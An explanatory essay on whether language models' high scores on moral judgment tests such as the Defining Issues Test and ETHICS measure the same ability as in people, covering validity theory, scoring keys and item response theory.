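# Do high machine scores on moral judgment tests measure the same thing as in humans?

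## What does it mean for a test to measure the same thing in people and machines?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and reply in text, so researchers can give them the questionnaires and tests that psychologists wrote for people. These have included tests of personality, of the ability to work out what others believe, and of moral judgment. Models now match or beat most people on several of the moral judgment tests. Whether such a score means the same thing for a model as for a person is a question about measurement. Psychologists and educators have worked on such questions for over a century, mostly with only people in mind.

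Suppose a test has fifty short scenarios, each followed by a question about whether someone in it acted wrongly. A woman and a language model each answer 45 questions correctly, so both score 90%.

If the test is a good one, the woman's score supports guesses about cases the test left out, such as how she would judge a quarrel at work. This is because the test's makers will have tried it on many people like her and found that high scorers differ from low scorers in other ways too. By itself, the model's score shows only that it gave the correct answer 45 times out of 50. Any further conclusion about the model needs an argument, and the one used for the woman relies on facts about people.

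Each question on a test is an item, and the score is the number or share of items answered correctly according to an answer key, which may come from a majority vote, experts or a theory. The construct is the property the test is meant to measure, here moral judgment ability, which nobody can observe directly. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, use a thermometer to distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury is only a number read off an instrument, but it counts as a measurement of temperature because people understand how heat makes mercury expand. Nobody has as good an understanding of how moral judgment produces answers on a test, even in people.

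Reliability is consistency. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, lists three forms of it: the same test gives similar scores on different days, differently worded versions of the test agree, and items meant for one construct go together. The classical way to write this down splits an observed score X into a true score T, the average over many imagined repetitions, and an error E:

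X = T + E

Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from variation in T. The correlation between a test and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the correlation can be at most about 0.63, even if the researcher measures the outcome perfectly. Established questionnaires for people usually have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90, and Lin finds that many measurements of language models fall well below that range under realistic conditions.

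A reliable test gives consistent scores, but those scores can still be wrong. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which goes to the top of its scale and gives the same wrong reading every time. A score is valid if it means what its users take it to mean, though theorists disagree about what this requires.

### Two accounts of validity

In the early 1950s, the usual way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with an accepted measure of the trait, such as a diagnosis or later performance. Many traits have no such measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. They called this set of laws a nomological network. Validating a test then means checking whether its scores behave as the laws predict.

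Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation alone is weak evidence, since the test might be measuring academic ambition. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results make anxiety a fairly strong explanation of the scores and ambition a weak one. Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers adopt a construct for as long as it is useful, but never demonstrate that it is correct.

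Later theorists, above all the psychologist Samuel Messick in 1989, folded the various kinds of validity into one argument about what scores mean. That view now governs the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which, as NCME's *Testing Standards* page records, three American professional bodies have published together since 1966. Validity here belongs to an interpretation of the scores, and evidence for an interpretation can come from five sources:

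- Test content. Do the items cover the domain? Lin gives the case of a moral reasoning study built only from trolley problems, dilemmas about diverting a runaway tram from several people to one. It would miss questions of care, virtue and local custom.
- Response processes. Do respondents reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes? If pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score means something other than weak mathematics.
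- Internal structure. Do answers to different items go together as the theory of the construct predicts?
- Relations to other variables, as in the anxiety example.
- Consequences. What happens when people act on the interpretation, for instance when a company lets a model give ethical advice because it scored well?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that this tradition confused being valid with having evidence of validity. On their account, a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. As Truong and Koyejo point out, this makes validity a yes-or-no matter of fact. A test can therefore be invalid despite strong evidence for its validity, or valid before anyone has shown that it is. Correlation between scores and the attribute is no longer enough. For example, children's shoe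 sizes correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

The two accounts can lead to opposite verdicts about a machine. Suppose the model's scores on the fifty scenarios stay the same from week to week, rise and fall from version to version together with its scores on three other moral tests, and match what experts say. A researcher gathering evidence would grow more confident that the scores reflect moral judgment. But suppose also that all four tests have been on the internet for years and that each version of the model had absorbed more of them than the last. On the causal account, the test was never valid for this model, because exposure to the items moved the scores. A test might also meet the causal conditions, without anyone yet being able to know it, while a strict follower of Cronbach and Meehl would have to withhold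 judgment. This is because nobody has a settled theory of what moral judgment in a machine should be related to, so there is no network to check the scores against.

A defender of the evidence-gathering account could fairly reply that it already includes studying response processes, and that a competent researcher would have looked for memorised items. The two camps can run many of the same studies, but they weigh the evidence differently. Under the causal account, no number of correlations makes up for not knowing what produced the answers. That seems the better rule for machines, since they have more ways to reach a correct answer than people do.

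On the causal account, the test may not be valid for the woman either. If moral judgment turns out to be a loose collection of skills with no common source, then no single attribute causes the scores. Truong and Koyejo describe network models, a family of statistical models based on this idea, in which skills affect one another directly and the total score only summarizes their state.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, discusses the numbers that statistical models assign to respondents to represent a construct. It argues that in tests of how people differ, the causal claim is about differences between people, not about what happens inside any one person. Differences in moral judgment ability may explain why one woman outscored her neighbour, but that does not establish that she has a component inside her called moral judgment ability.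 When machines take the test, researchers therefore have to ask which differences they are explaining. Ability may explain the gaps between people, and the amount of training text may explain the gaps between machines, but neither explains why the woman and a machine got the same score.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This text includes philosophy, advice columns and court rulings, and may include published psychological tests. Further training then shapes how the model replies. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative replies and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. Many recent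 models also write out reasoning before they answer.

When the model answers an item, it computes a number z for every token that could come next, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that at T = 1 the answer "wrong" has a probability of 0.7 and "acceptable" has 0.3. Over a hundred runs, about thirty answers will be "acceptable". At T = 0.5 the number falls to about sixteen, and as T approaches zero it falls to none. The same model can therefore look undecided or firm depending on a setting that has no counterpart in people.

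This creates practical problems. Lin notes that the temperature that gives the most repeatable answers may be the one least like ordinary use. Some studies wrongly analyse repeated replies from one model as if they came from separate respondents. Companies also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so a reliability figure may not hold for a later version with the same name.

### Why validity in people does not carry over

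All the evidence supporting a human test comes from human samples. Under Standard 1.2 of the *Standards relating validity to interpretations*, test developers should state clearly which populations a test is appropriate for. A psychologist who did this before language models existed could not have meant to include them.

Test makers also rely on unwritten assumptions about the people who take their tests. An eye chart measures eyesight only if the patient has not memorized the letters. If the patient has, the same correct answers are no evidence of good eyesight. Likewise, someone who judges fifty moral scenarios well has normally grown up among other people, has both suffered unfair treatment and treated others unfairly, and has never seen the answer key. Because test makers can assume all this about a person, they can treat fifty answers as evidence of a wide range of conduct. They cannot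 safely assume any of it about a model, so, in Lin's words, "changing the respondent changes what the score could mean".

Lin gives the example of anxiety. A model can endorse the sentence "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people presupposes a self that lasts over time and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established either in current models. How far this applies to moral judgment is open to dispute, since judging that a stranger was cheated may depend less on having a body than worrying does. Lin also holds that models produce text about moral matters by statistical pattern matching rather than by the evaluative processes that define moral reasoning. The training method alone can't establish this as a general claim. Developers train models to predict the next token, but that doesn't tell us what calculations a model carries out internally to do the task well. Only studies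 of those calculations, or of behaviour that depends on them, can settle the matter.

A difference in machinery does not rule out a common construct either. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute "of people", but their theory allows two very different procedures to measure the same thing if both connect to the same place in the network. Physicists can speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although no single instrument could measure both, because a well-tested theory of heat connects the two measurements. Moral psychology has no equally well-tested theory that covers both people and machines, so the claim that a test measures the same thing in both needs support from direct comparisons.

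Cronbach and Meehl also repeat a rule about coaching that applies well to models. If coaching improves both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, the test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but it is a poor one if only the scores improve. Developers coach their models heavily, so a model that gains ten points on a moral test after further training has become better at moral judgment only if the gain also shows up in situations unlike the test.

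Tests originally written for language models have this problem too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such tests from leading conferences. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

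### Three things a model's score could reflect

The test may measure the same construct in the model as in the woman, and on the same scale, so that 90% stands for the same amount of ability in both. This is a strong claim that needs several kinds of evidence at once. Scenarios that people find hard should also be hard for models. The answers should show measurement invariance, which means that scores relate to the construct in the same way in both groups. Changing a morally important fact in a scenario should change the verdict, but relabelling the answer options should not. The scores should also predict what the model does outside the test. A weaker possibility is that the model has the ability but the test overstates it, perhaps because some items are unusually easy for a system with a vast memory. The test would then measure the same construct in both, but equal scores would not mean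 equal ability.

Alternatively, a different construct could be producing similar answers, most obviously knowledge of what people usually say about such cases. A well-read foreigner can know a country's etiquette this way without caring about any of it. Such knowledge would be a real and stable property, so the scores could be highly reliable and agree across many moral tests. The difference would show in the model's errors. It would fail on cases unlike anything in its training text, or where the usual opinion conflicts with the relevant facts, and the items it most often got wrong would not be the ones people find hard.

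Some researchers would count knowledge of common opinion as moral judgment. Anyone who wants to measure moral competence, which means giving the right answer because of the considerations that make it right, will treat that knowledge as a different construct. Cronbach and Meehl foresaw this kind of impasse. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it has failed.

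The score may also not measure any stable construct, and the 90% may depend on the particular wording and option labels used. Lin calls such results measurement phantoms. In one personality study that Lin cites, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In another, Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in moral dilemmas on which GPT models had seemed to show human-like preferences, and many of the preferences reversed.

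Reversals of that kind are good evidence against a stable construct in those models on those items. Consistent answers are weaker evidence for one. Lin reports that models can give coherent answers to famous questionnaires but lose that coherence once the wording differs from their training data, so the most useful items are ones that no model can have been trained on. The answer may also differ between models, or between parts of the same test. A model could have a stable construct for promises and theft while its verdicts on rarer dilemmas still depend on the labels.

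## Which moral judgment tests have models taken, and what do the scores count?

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one had models give verdicts on cases, and 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard. A model that scores 90% has agreed 90% of the time with a theory of moral development, the common view of a group or a panel of experts, depending on who wrote the answer key.

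Some well-known moral questionnaires have no answer key. People who fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rate how much various considerations matter to their moral judgments, and researchers group the ratings under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues used this questionnaire to study GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*. Rating loyalty highly doesn't make someone better at morality than rating it low. The scores describe an outlook, so it makes no sense to say that a model beats people on this questionnaire or has more moral ability.

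### The Defining Issues Test

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is scored using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages. At stages 1 and 2, people think about punishment and self-interest. At stage 3 they care about other people's approval, and at stage 4 about law and social order. At stages 5 and 6, which Kohlberg called postconventional, they reason from principles such as justice and individual rights, even when those principles conflict with the law. Kohlberg determined people's stages by interviewing them about dilemmas. James Rest turned this method into a multiple-choice test, which he first published in 1974.

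In the best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, and he is considering stealing the drug she needs from its inventor. The respondent says whether he should steal it or answers "can't decide", then rates twelve considerations for importance and ranks the top four. Most represent a stage in Kohlberg's theory, and a few are nonsense, included to catch people who aren't reading carefully.

The usual result, the P-score, depends only on the ranking. A postconventional consideration earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth, and the scorer multiplies the total by ten:

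P = 10 × (4a₁ + 3a₂ + 2a₃ + a₄)

Each a is 1 if the consideration at that rank is postconventional and 0 if it isn't. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a respondent who ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 in that order, where only 12 and 3 are postconventional. The score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The verdict on whether Heinz should steal the drug doesn't count toward the score, so two people who disagree about it can both score 60.

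Someone who ranked items at random would still score points. If k of the twelve considerations are postconventional, each of the four ranks has a k/12 chance of holding one. The ranks carry 10 points in total, so the expected score, as a percentage of those points, is 100k/12, which is 25 when k is 3 and 33.3 when k is 4. Tanmay and colleagues used three dilemmas with k = 3 and six with k = 4, so random ranking would average 30.56.

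They also report typical human scores from earlier surveys: about 20 for junior high pupils, 30 for senior high pupils, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. The youngest group does worse than random ranking because these pupils prefer considerations from the lower stages. On an arithmetic test, by contrast, children who couldn't do the sums would guess and score around chance. So a low P-score reflects a preference, and it counts as low ability only if preferring principles is better.

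Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) accept this openly in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*. They state that "higher is better" in a philosophical sense, and list critics who think that Kohlberg's theory is culturally biased or passes off a political ideology as cognitive development. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) offers evidence against the political criticism, reporting that P-scores still correlated 0.40 with support for civil liberties after controlling for religious and political conservatism. This suggests that the test measures more than politics in people, though researchers also dispute whether it measures something distinct from verbal ability. The correlation doesn't show that the higher stages are morally better, and a critic who rejects that premise will read a model's high P-score as a description of its style of thought.

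### What models have scored

Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models five of the original dilemmas and four new ones, written partly so that they could not have been in any model's training data. They shuffled the considerations and answer options to make 48 versions of each dilemma. GPT-3 scored 29.84, about the same as random ranking, and often chose the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 55.68, in the graduate student range, and the other five models scored about as well as ordinary adults.

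GPT-4's scores varied widely between dilemmas. It did very well on whether a principal should stop a controversial student newspaper. It did badly on a new dilemma about a teacher in India who could rent a room only if he hid from his vegetarian neighbours that he ate meat. Every model did poorly on whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. The averages with and without that dilemma imply that GPT-4 scored about 31 on it, compared with 25 for random ranking. The label "graduate level" is also imprecise, because the human ranges come from the original test and nobody had established human norms for the four new dilemmas.

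Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, translated the nine dilemmas into five more languages. The models they tested scored much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, and ChatGPT did no better than random ranking in Hindi. A person who read Hindi badly would probably lose points as well, so the lower scores may reflect reading ability more than morality.

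Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, gave ChatGPT a simplified, 24-question version of the Defining Issues Test (DIT), on which the P-score is the percentage of postconventional choices. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports results for seven models on the DIT-2, the 1999 revision with five updated dilemmas. Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, ran the DIT-2 ten times on each of four models in August 2025.

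| Study | Version | Model P-scores | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanmay and colleagues | Five original dilemmas, four new | GPT-3: 29.8; GPT-4: 55.7 | Adults and college students 40–46; graduate students 53–63 |
| Han | Simplified, three dilemmas | ChatGPT: 45.8 | Mean of 1,596 undergraduates 52.6 |
| *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* | DIT-2 | ChatGPT-3.5: 18; ChatGPT-4: 44; ChatGPT-4o: 44; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 72 | Graduate-level participants 38.5–42.3 |
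| Han and Chua | DIT-2, mean of ten runs | Claude 4.1: 57.6; ChatGPT-4o: 59.4; Claude 4: 63.0; ChatGPT 5: 63.8 | None |

Newer models mostly score higher, but a single score is hard to trust. ChatGPT-4o scored 44 in one study and 59.4 in another on the same version of the test, a gap about as large as the one between ordinary adults and graduate students. Han and Chua's ten runs varied little, with standard deviations between 1 and 3 points, so the difference probably comes from something that stayed fixed within each study, such as the prompts or the version of the model. Repeating a test in one set-up can therefore make a score look more reliable than it is.

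The human averages used for comparison also vary. In *DIT2*, college seniors averaged 33.7 and students in graduate and professional schools averaged 53.9, but most of the second group were dentistry students. *Moral reasoning development* (2024) gives norms in which scores generally rise with education, though not consistently. A model with a P-score of 44 would match the average adult in the first row of the table, but it would be below the average undergraduate in the second row and above graduate level in the third.

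### Recognising principles and producing them

The DIT is less demanding than Kohlberg's interviews were. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* points out that recognising a good argument is easier than producing one, and that interviewers rarely heard postconventional reasoning.

Models may show the reverse pattern, scoring higher when they answer in their own words than when they rank considerations. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had 13 models answer six dilemmas in their own words and used other models to assign each answer to a stage. The scoring models placed 86% of the answers at stage 5 or 6, against about 20% for people. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas. None of the models in the table gave as much as 86% of its ranking points to postconventional considerations, and GPT-4's rankings were uneven.

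The two measures use different scales and come from different models, but the design of the DIT suggests why such a gap might exist. Its items are deliberately short and cryptic, so that respondents have to fill in the rest of the argument. To pick the principled consideration out of twelve fragments, a model has to connect a principle to the case. It can write about human dignity in response to almost any dilemma without doing so.

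Kasat and colleagues call their result "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally lies behind it. Tanmay and colleagues had already suggested that GPT-4's score might come from examples of postconventional reasoning in its later training. This is plausible, since people who compare replies may well prefer those that appeal to rights and fairness. But the missing development is weak evidence that models have learned only the language, because models have no childhood and we have no reason to expect them to pass through the stages in order. Someone with firm principles would also give similar kinds of reasons across dilemmas.

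The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* explains that the ways of thinking people bring to the test are "presumably" the ones that guide their decisions elsewhere. Hundreds of studies of people support that inference. For models, the P-score so far counts only how often they put the statements that Kohlberg's theory favours at the top of a list.

### Keys written by experts

The *Exploring* study also included a test scored against experts' answers, the Intermediate Concepts Measure for Educational Leaders, which covers ethical problems in running schools. Respondents judge possible actions and reasons, and score well when they agree with the expert panel. Which model ranks higher in moral judgment can depend on who wrote the scoring key. Gemini Advanced came first on the experts' test with 0.90 out of 1, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 0.86, although Claude had beaten it by 8 points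 on the DIT-2. Grok scored higher than ChatGPT-4 on the DIT-2, 48 to 44, but much lower on the experts' test, 0.61 to 0.78.

Experts can grade reasons as well as verdicts. In MoReBench, for example, they list the considerations that a good answer should raise or avoid. This makes it harder to score well by guessing the verdict, but it also makes the score depend on the experts' moral views. Experts from one profession or country may share assumptions that none of them notices.

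### Labels from a crowd

The best-known moral test written for models is ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It covers justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday moral judgment. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) reports that Hendrycks's team copied some text from Reddit and paid crowd workers to write and judge other scenarios. The team treated cases with 95% agreement as clear-cut and cases with 40% to 60% agreement as ambiguous.

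Everyday scenarios from ETHICS also appear in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that developers long used to compare models. Each of these questions describes two acts, and the model chooses among the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", so random guessing would score 25%. If a model judged single acts correctly 90% of the time and its errors on the two acts were independent, it would get about 81% of the questions right. The format alone can therefore make a model look worse at moral judgment than it is.

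Clear-cut cases hardly distinguish one person from another. If 95% of people agree on every item, the average person scores 95%, and a perfect respondent scores only 5 points higher. High scores on such items are good evidence that a model knows what nearly everyone thinks about, for example, stealing from a friend, but poor evidence of how it would handle a case that people find hard.

Stoltz and colleagues object that the panels were small, apparently five to seven workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and later ten in India. They doubt that such panels could capture a general moral faculty, if one exists. Small panels also make cases look clearer than they are. Suppose 80% of the population thinks an act is wrong. The chance that six randomly chosen workers all say so is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so about a quarter of such cases would look unanimous. In those cases, the answer key would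 count the 20% of people who disagree as wrong.

They also ask of the MMLU items, "Moral according to whom?" The answer is in the items, which specify ordinary moral standards in the United States as of 2020. Taken literally, each item is a question about what Americans think, and a model could answer it correctly even if its own moral judgments contradicted theirs.

Reddit quarrels also differ in subject matter from the DIT's dilemmas. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* separates macromorality, which concerns laws and institutions, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those around them, and argues that Kohlberg's theory is more useful for macromorality. The Reddit quarrels mostly involve micromorality, and a person or a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

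### Competence as knowledge of the shared answer

Anthropologists have long had to test people without an answer key. A researcher who asks villagers which illnesses are contagious may want to learn what the village believes, but villagers' answers differ. Romney, Weller and Batchelder offered a solution in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), now known as cultural consensus theory. It uses only the pattern of agreement among respondents to estimate the shared answers and how well each respondent knows them.

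Suppose every question has L possible answers. Respondent i knows the shared answer with probability Dᵢ, which the theory calls competence, and otherwise guesses at random. Two respondents i and j both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, in which case they agree. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability 1/L. The probability that they agree is therefore

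M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

The researcher observes M and solves for the product of the two competences:

DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1) / (L − 1)

Three respondents yield three products, enough to find each person's competence. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Ana agrees with Ben on 86% of them and with Carl on 81.5%, and Ben agrees with Carl on 78%. The products are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, so Ana's competence is 0.9, Ben's is 0.8 and Carl's is 0.7. The researcher can then reconstruct the answer key by giving Ana's answers the most weight.

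All the answers came from the group, so competence here can only mean knowledge of what the group believes. If the village is wrong about which illnesses spread, the most competent villager is the one who best knows the village's mistaken beliefs. Scores based on a majority-vote answer key also measure knowledge of the group's beliefs, because a majority vote is a simpler way to find the shared answer.

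The method assumes that the group has one set of shared answers. A population may have two sets on euthanasia, and a respondent's competence then depends on which one the researcher uses as the standard. The method also assumes that people agree only because they know the shared answer or happen to make the same guess. Models trained on similar text could easily break this assumption by making the same mistakes. If a researcher pooled ten such models with ten people, the formula would count the models' shared mistakes as knowledge, and the estimated answer key would shift towards them.

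### Why reporting the average beats most people

On other tests, respondents rate things such as how acceptable an act is on a scale from −4 to 4, and a population's average rating counts as the correct answer. Norm-prediction studies score people and models by how far their ratings are from that average. A respondent who knows the average will beat almost everyone on such a test.

Write a person's rating as m + e, where m is the average and e is that person's deviation from it. Across people, e has a standard deviation of s. The person's error is the size of e, ignoring its sign. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the expected error is

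E|e| = s√(2/π) ≈ 0.8s

A respondent who always reports m has no error. If s is 1.5 points, the typical person misses m by 1.2 points. That doesn't mean anyone made a mistake, because each person was giving their own opinion.

The advantage grows with the length of the test. Over 50 items, a person's small and large errors tend to average out, so almost everyone's average error is close to 0.8s. If deviations on different items are unrelated, the standard deviation of these averages is only about 0.085s. A model with an average error of 0.5s, which is far from perfect, would then beat all but about 2 people in 10,000. The real figure would be less extreme because some people's views are consistently closer to the average than others'. Still, outperforming 99% of people on such a test is much less impressive than it sounds.

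The same thing happens with majority labels. On acts that 80% of people call wrong, people match the majority label 80% of the time on average, while someone who always reports the majority view scores 100%. Language models are well placed to report the majority view because developers train them on text by millions of people.

Models don't always match people's average ratings, however. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research led by Matthew Grizzard in which two GPT models predicted how people would judge 60 situations. Their predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both findings can be true because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the ratings. A model that doubled every average rating would correlate perfectly with people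 but be wrong about every situation except the neutral ones.

### Is knowing the average a moral ability?

There is a good argument that a respondent who reports the average human rating can give better answers than most people. If moral questions have correct answers, and each person's rating is the correct answer plus some personal bias, then the biases partly cancel in the average. The average is therefore closer to the truth than most individual ratings.

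But averaging only removes biases that differ between people. A prejudice that everyone in the population shares remains in full in the average, and therefore in the answer key. In a society that accepted slavery, a person who opposed it would have lost marks on every question about it, while someone who merely repeated the common view would have received full marks.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, and that different ways of combining their judgments give different answer keys, with no principled way to choose between them. The combined judgments may also be incoherent. Suppose three people agree that breaking a promise is wrong if, and only if, someone made the promise and it was still binding. Ana thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the promise was made but had lapsed. Carl thinks it would have been binding but nobody made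 it. By majority vote, the promise was made and was binding, but breaking it was not wrong, so a model that matched this key perfectly would give contradictory answers.

One survey of 69 papers recommends testing whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Only 10 of those papers measured whether verdicts were reasonable. Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, but that is easier to agree on than a single correct rating for every case.

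Knowing shared norms seems to be part of moral ability, so a high score on a test with a consensus key deserves some credit. Whether a joke at a funeral is cruel depends partly on how the mourners will take it, and whether someone has jumped a queue depends on local rules. A person with excellent principles who didn't know such things would often hurt people. But knowing shared norms is only part of moral ability, and where the consensus is mistaken, a respondent who shares the mistake gets the point over one who understands better.

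## Can people and models be placed on one ability scale?

A total score gives every item the same weight, so a correct answer about stealing from a friend counts as much as one about a dilemma that divides most people. Item response theory, which large testing programmes have used for decades, instead models the probability that a particular respondent will answer a particular item correctly. It estimates an ability for each respondent and a difficulty for each item, and puts both on one scale. If it worked for people and language models together, it would express their abilities in the same units, even if they had answered different scenarios.

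### How item response theory works

In the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the respondent answers the item correctly, θ (theta) is the respondent's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

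The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a is 2, respondents with abilities of −1 and 1 have a 12% and an 88% chance of answering correctly, so one answer is good evidence of which ability a respondent has. If a is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, and one answer is weak evidence.

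The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so researchers usually set the average ability in their sample to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. A researcher who estimates abilities for people and language models separately therefore gets two scales. An ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average person on the first scale, and one above the average language model on the second. To join the scales, the researcher needs anchor items, which are assumed to work the same way in both groups.

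### Two respondents with the same total

Suppose a test has four items, all with a difficulty of 0. Two have a discrimination of 2 and two have 0.5. A woman answers only the first pair correctly, and a language model answers only the second pair correctly, so each scores 2 out of 4. The Rasch model treats all four items as equally discriminating and gives both an ability of 0. The two-parameter model adds up the discriminations of the items each respondent got right, which come to 4 for the woman and 1 for the language model. Under the two-parameter model, the best estimates of their abilities are 0.86 for the woman and −0.86 for the language model.

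*Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, considers tests where the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It proves that the total score on such a test contains all the test's information about ability only if the Rasch model is true. Anyone who reports a plain percentage as a measure of ability is therefore assuming the Rasch model.

Difficulty affects the comparison differently. Suppose two items both have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of −2 and 2. One respondent gets only the easy item right, and another gets only the hard one right. Both statistical models give them the same ability, but at any level of ability, the first result is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second. Respondents who keep failing easy items and passing hard ones don't fit the statistical model, and person-fit statistics are designed to detect them.

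Groups with equal scores can still differ greatly in which questions they find hard. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, took pupils' answers to a mathematics test and shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions, which left every pupil's score unchanged. The question difficulties estimated from the shuffled answers correlated at only 0.07 with the original ones.

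### What the models assume

Item response models of this kind rest on four assumptions:

- One dimension. A single ability accounts for everything that the items have in common.
- Local independence. Among respondents with the same ability, success on one item says nothing about success on another. Three scenarios about the same family quarrel could break this, because someone who misreads the quarrel may get all three wrong.
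- Rising curves. More ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer.
- The same item parameters for everyone. An item's difficulty and discrimination don't depend on who is answering.

The first and third together imply that a respondent with more ability than another should have at least as good a chance on every item. Language models break this rule. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions. Two versions of Llama 3 differed by only seven correct answers overall, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Two versions of a smaller model had nearly the same score on a set of 250 questions, yet one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A and the other about 35 points better when it was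 C.

Luo and colleagues added two terms to the Rasch model, one for how well each language model suits each item and one for the language model's tendency to do well when a particular answer is correct. Leaving out the second term moved the ranks of two language models, whose total scores differed by 14, hundreds of places in opposite directions. The problem could be serious for moral tests that offer only "wrong" and "not wrong" as answers. A language model that leans towards "wrong" will look able on items where the act is wrong and unable on the rest, so its estimated ability will depend on how many items of each kind the test contains.

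The fourth assumption is in dispute when people and language models share a scale. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, give a method for combining two kinds of test record and state that using common item parameters assumes measurement invariance across the groups. Fitting people and models together therefore can't establish that the items work the same way for both. Researchers need to test separately for differential item functioning.

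### What counts as a respondent

In a test of people, each person is one respondent. With a language model, the respondent could be a single run, the model with a particular prompt and temperature, or the model across all the ways people use it. The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to estimate.

Suppose a researcher runs one language model twenty times on an item and it answers correctly 14 times. This estimates its chance of success at 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. More runs would make the estimate more precise. But they would tell the researcher almost nothing more about how hard the item is for language models in general, since, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, repeated queries to a fixed model do not add independent respondents. A standard formula shows how little they add. If n runs have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

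n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. With twenty runs and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1.

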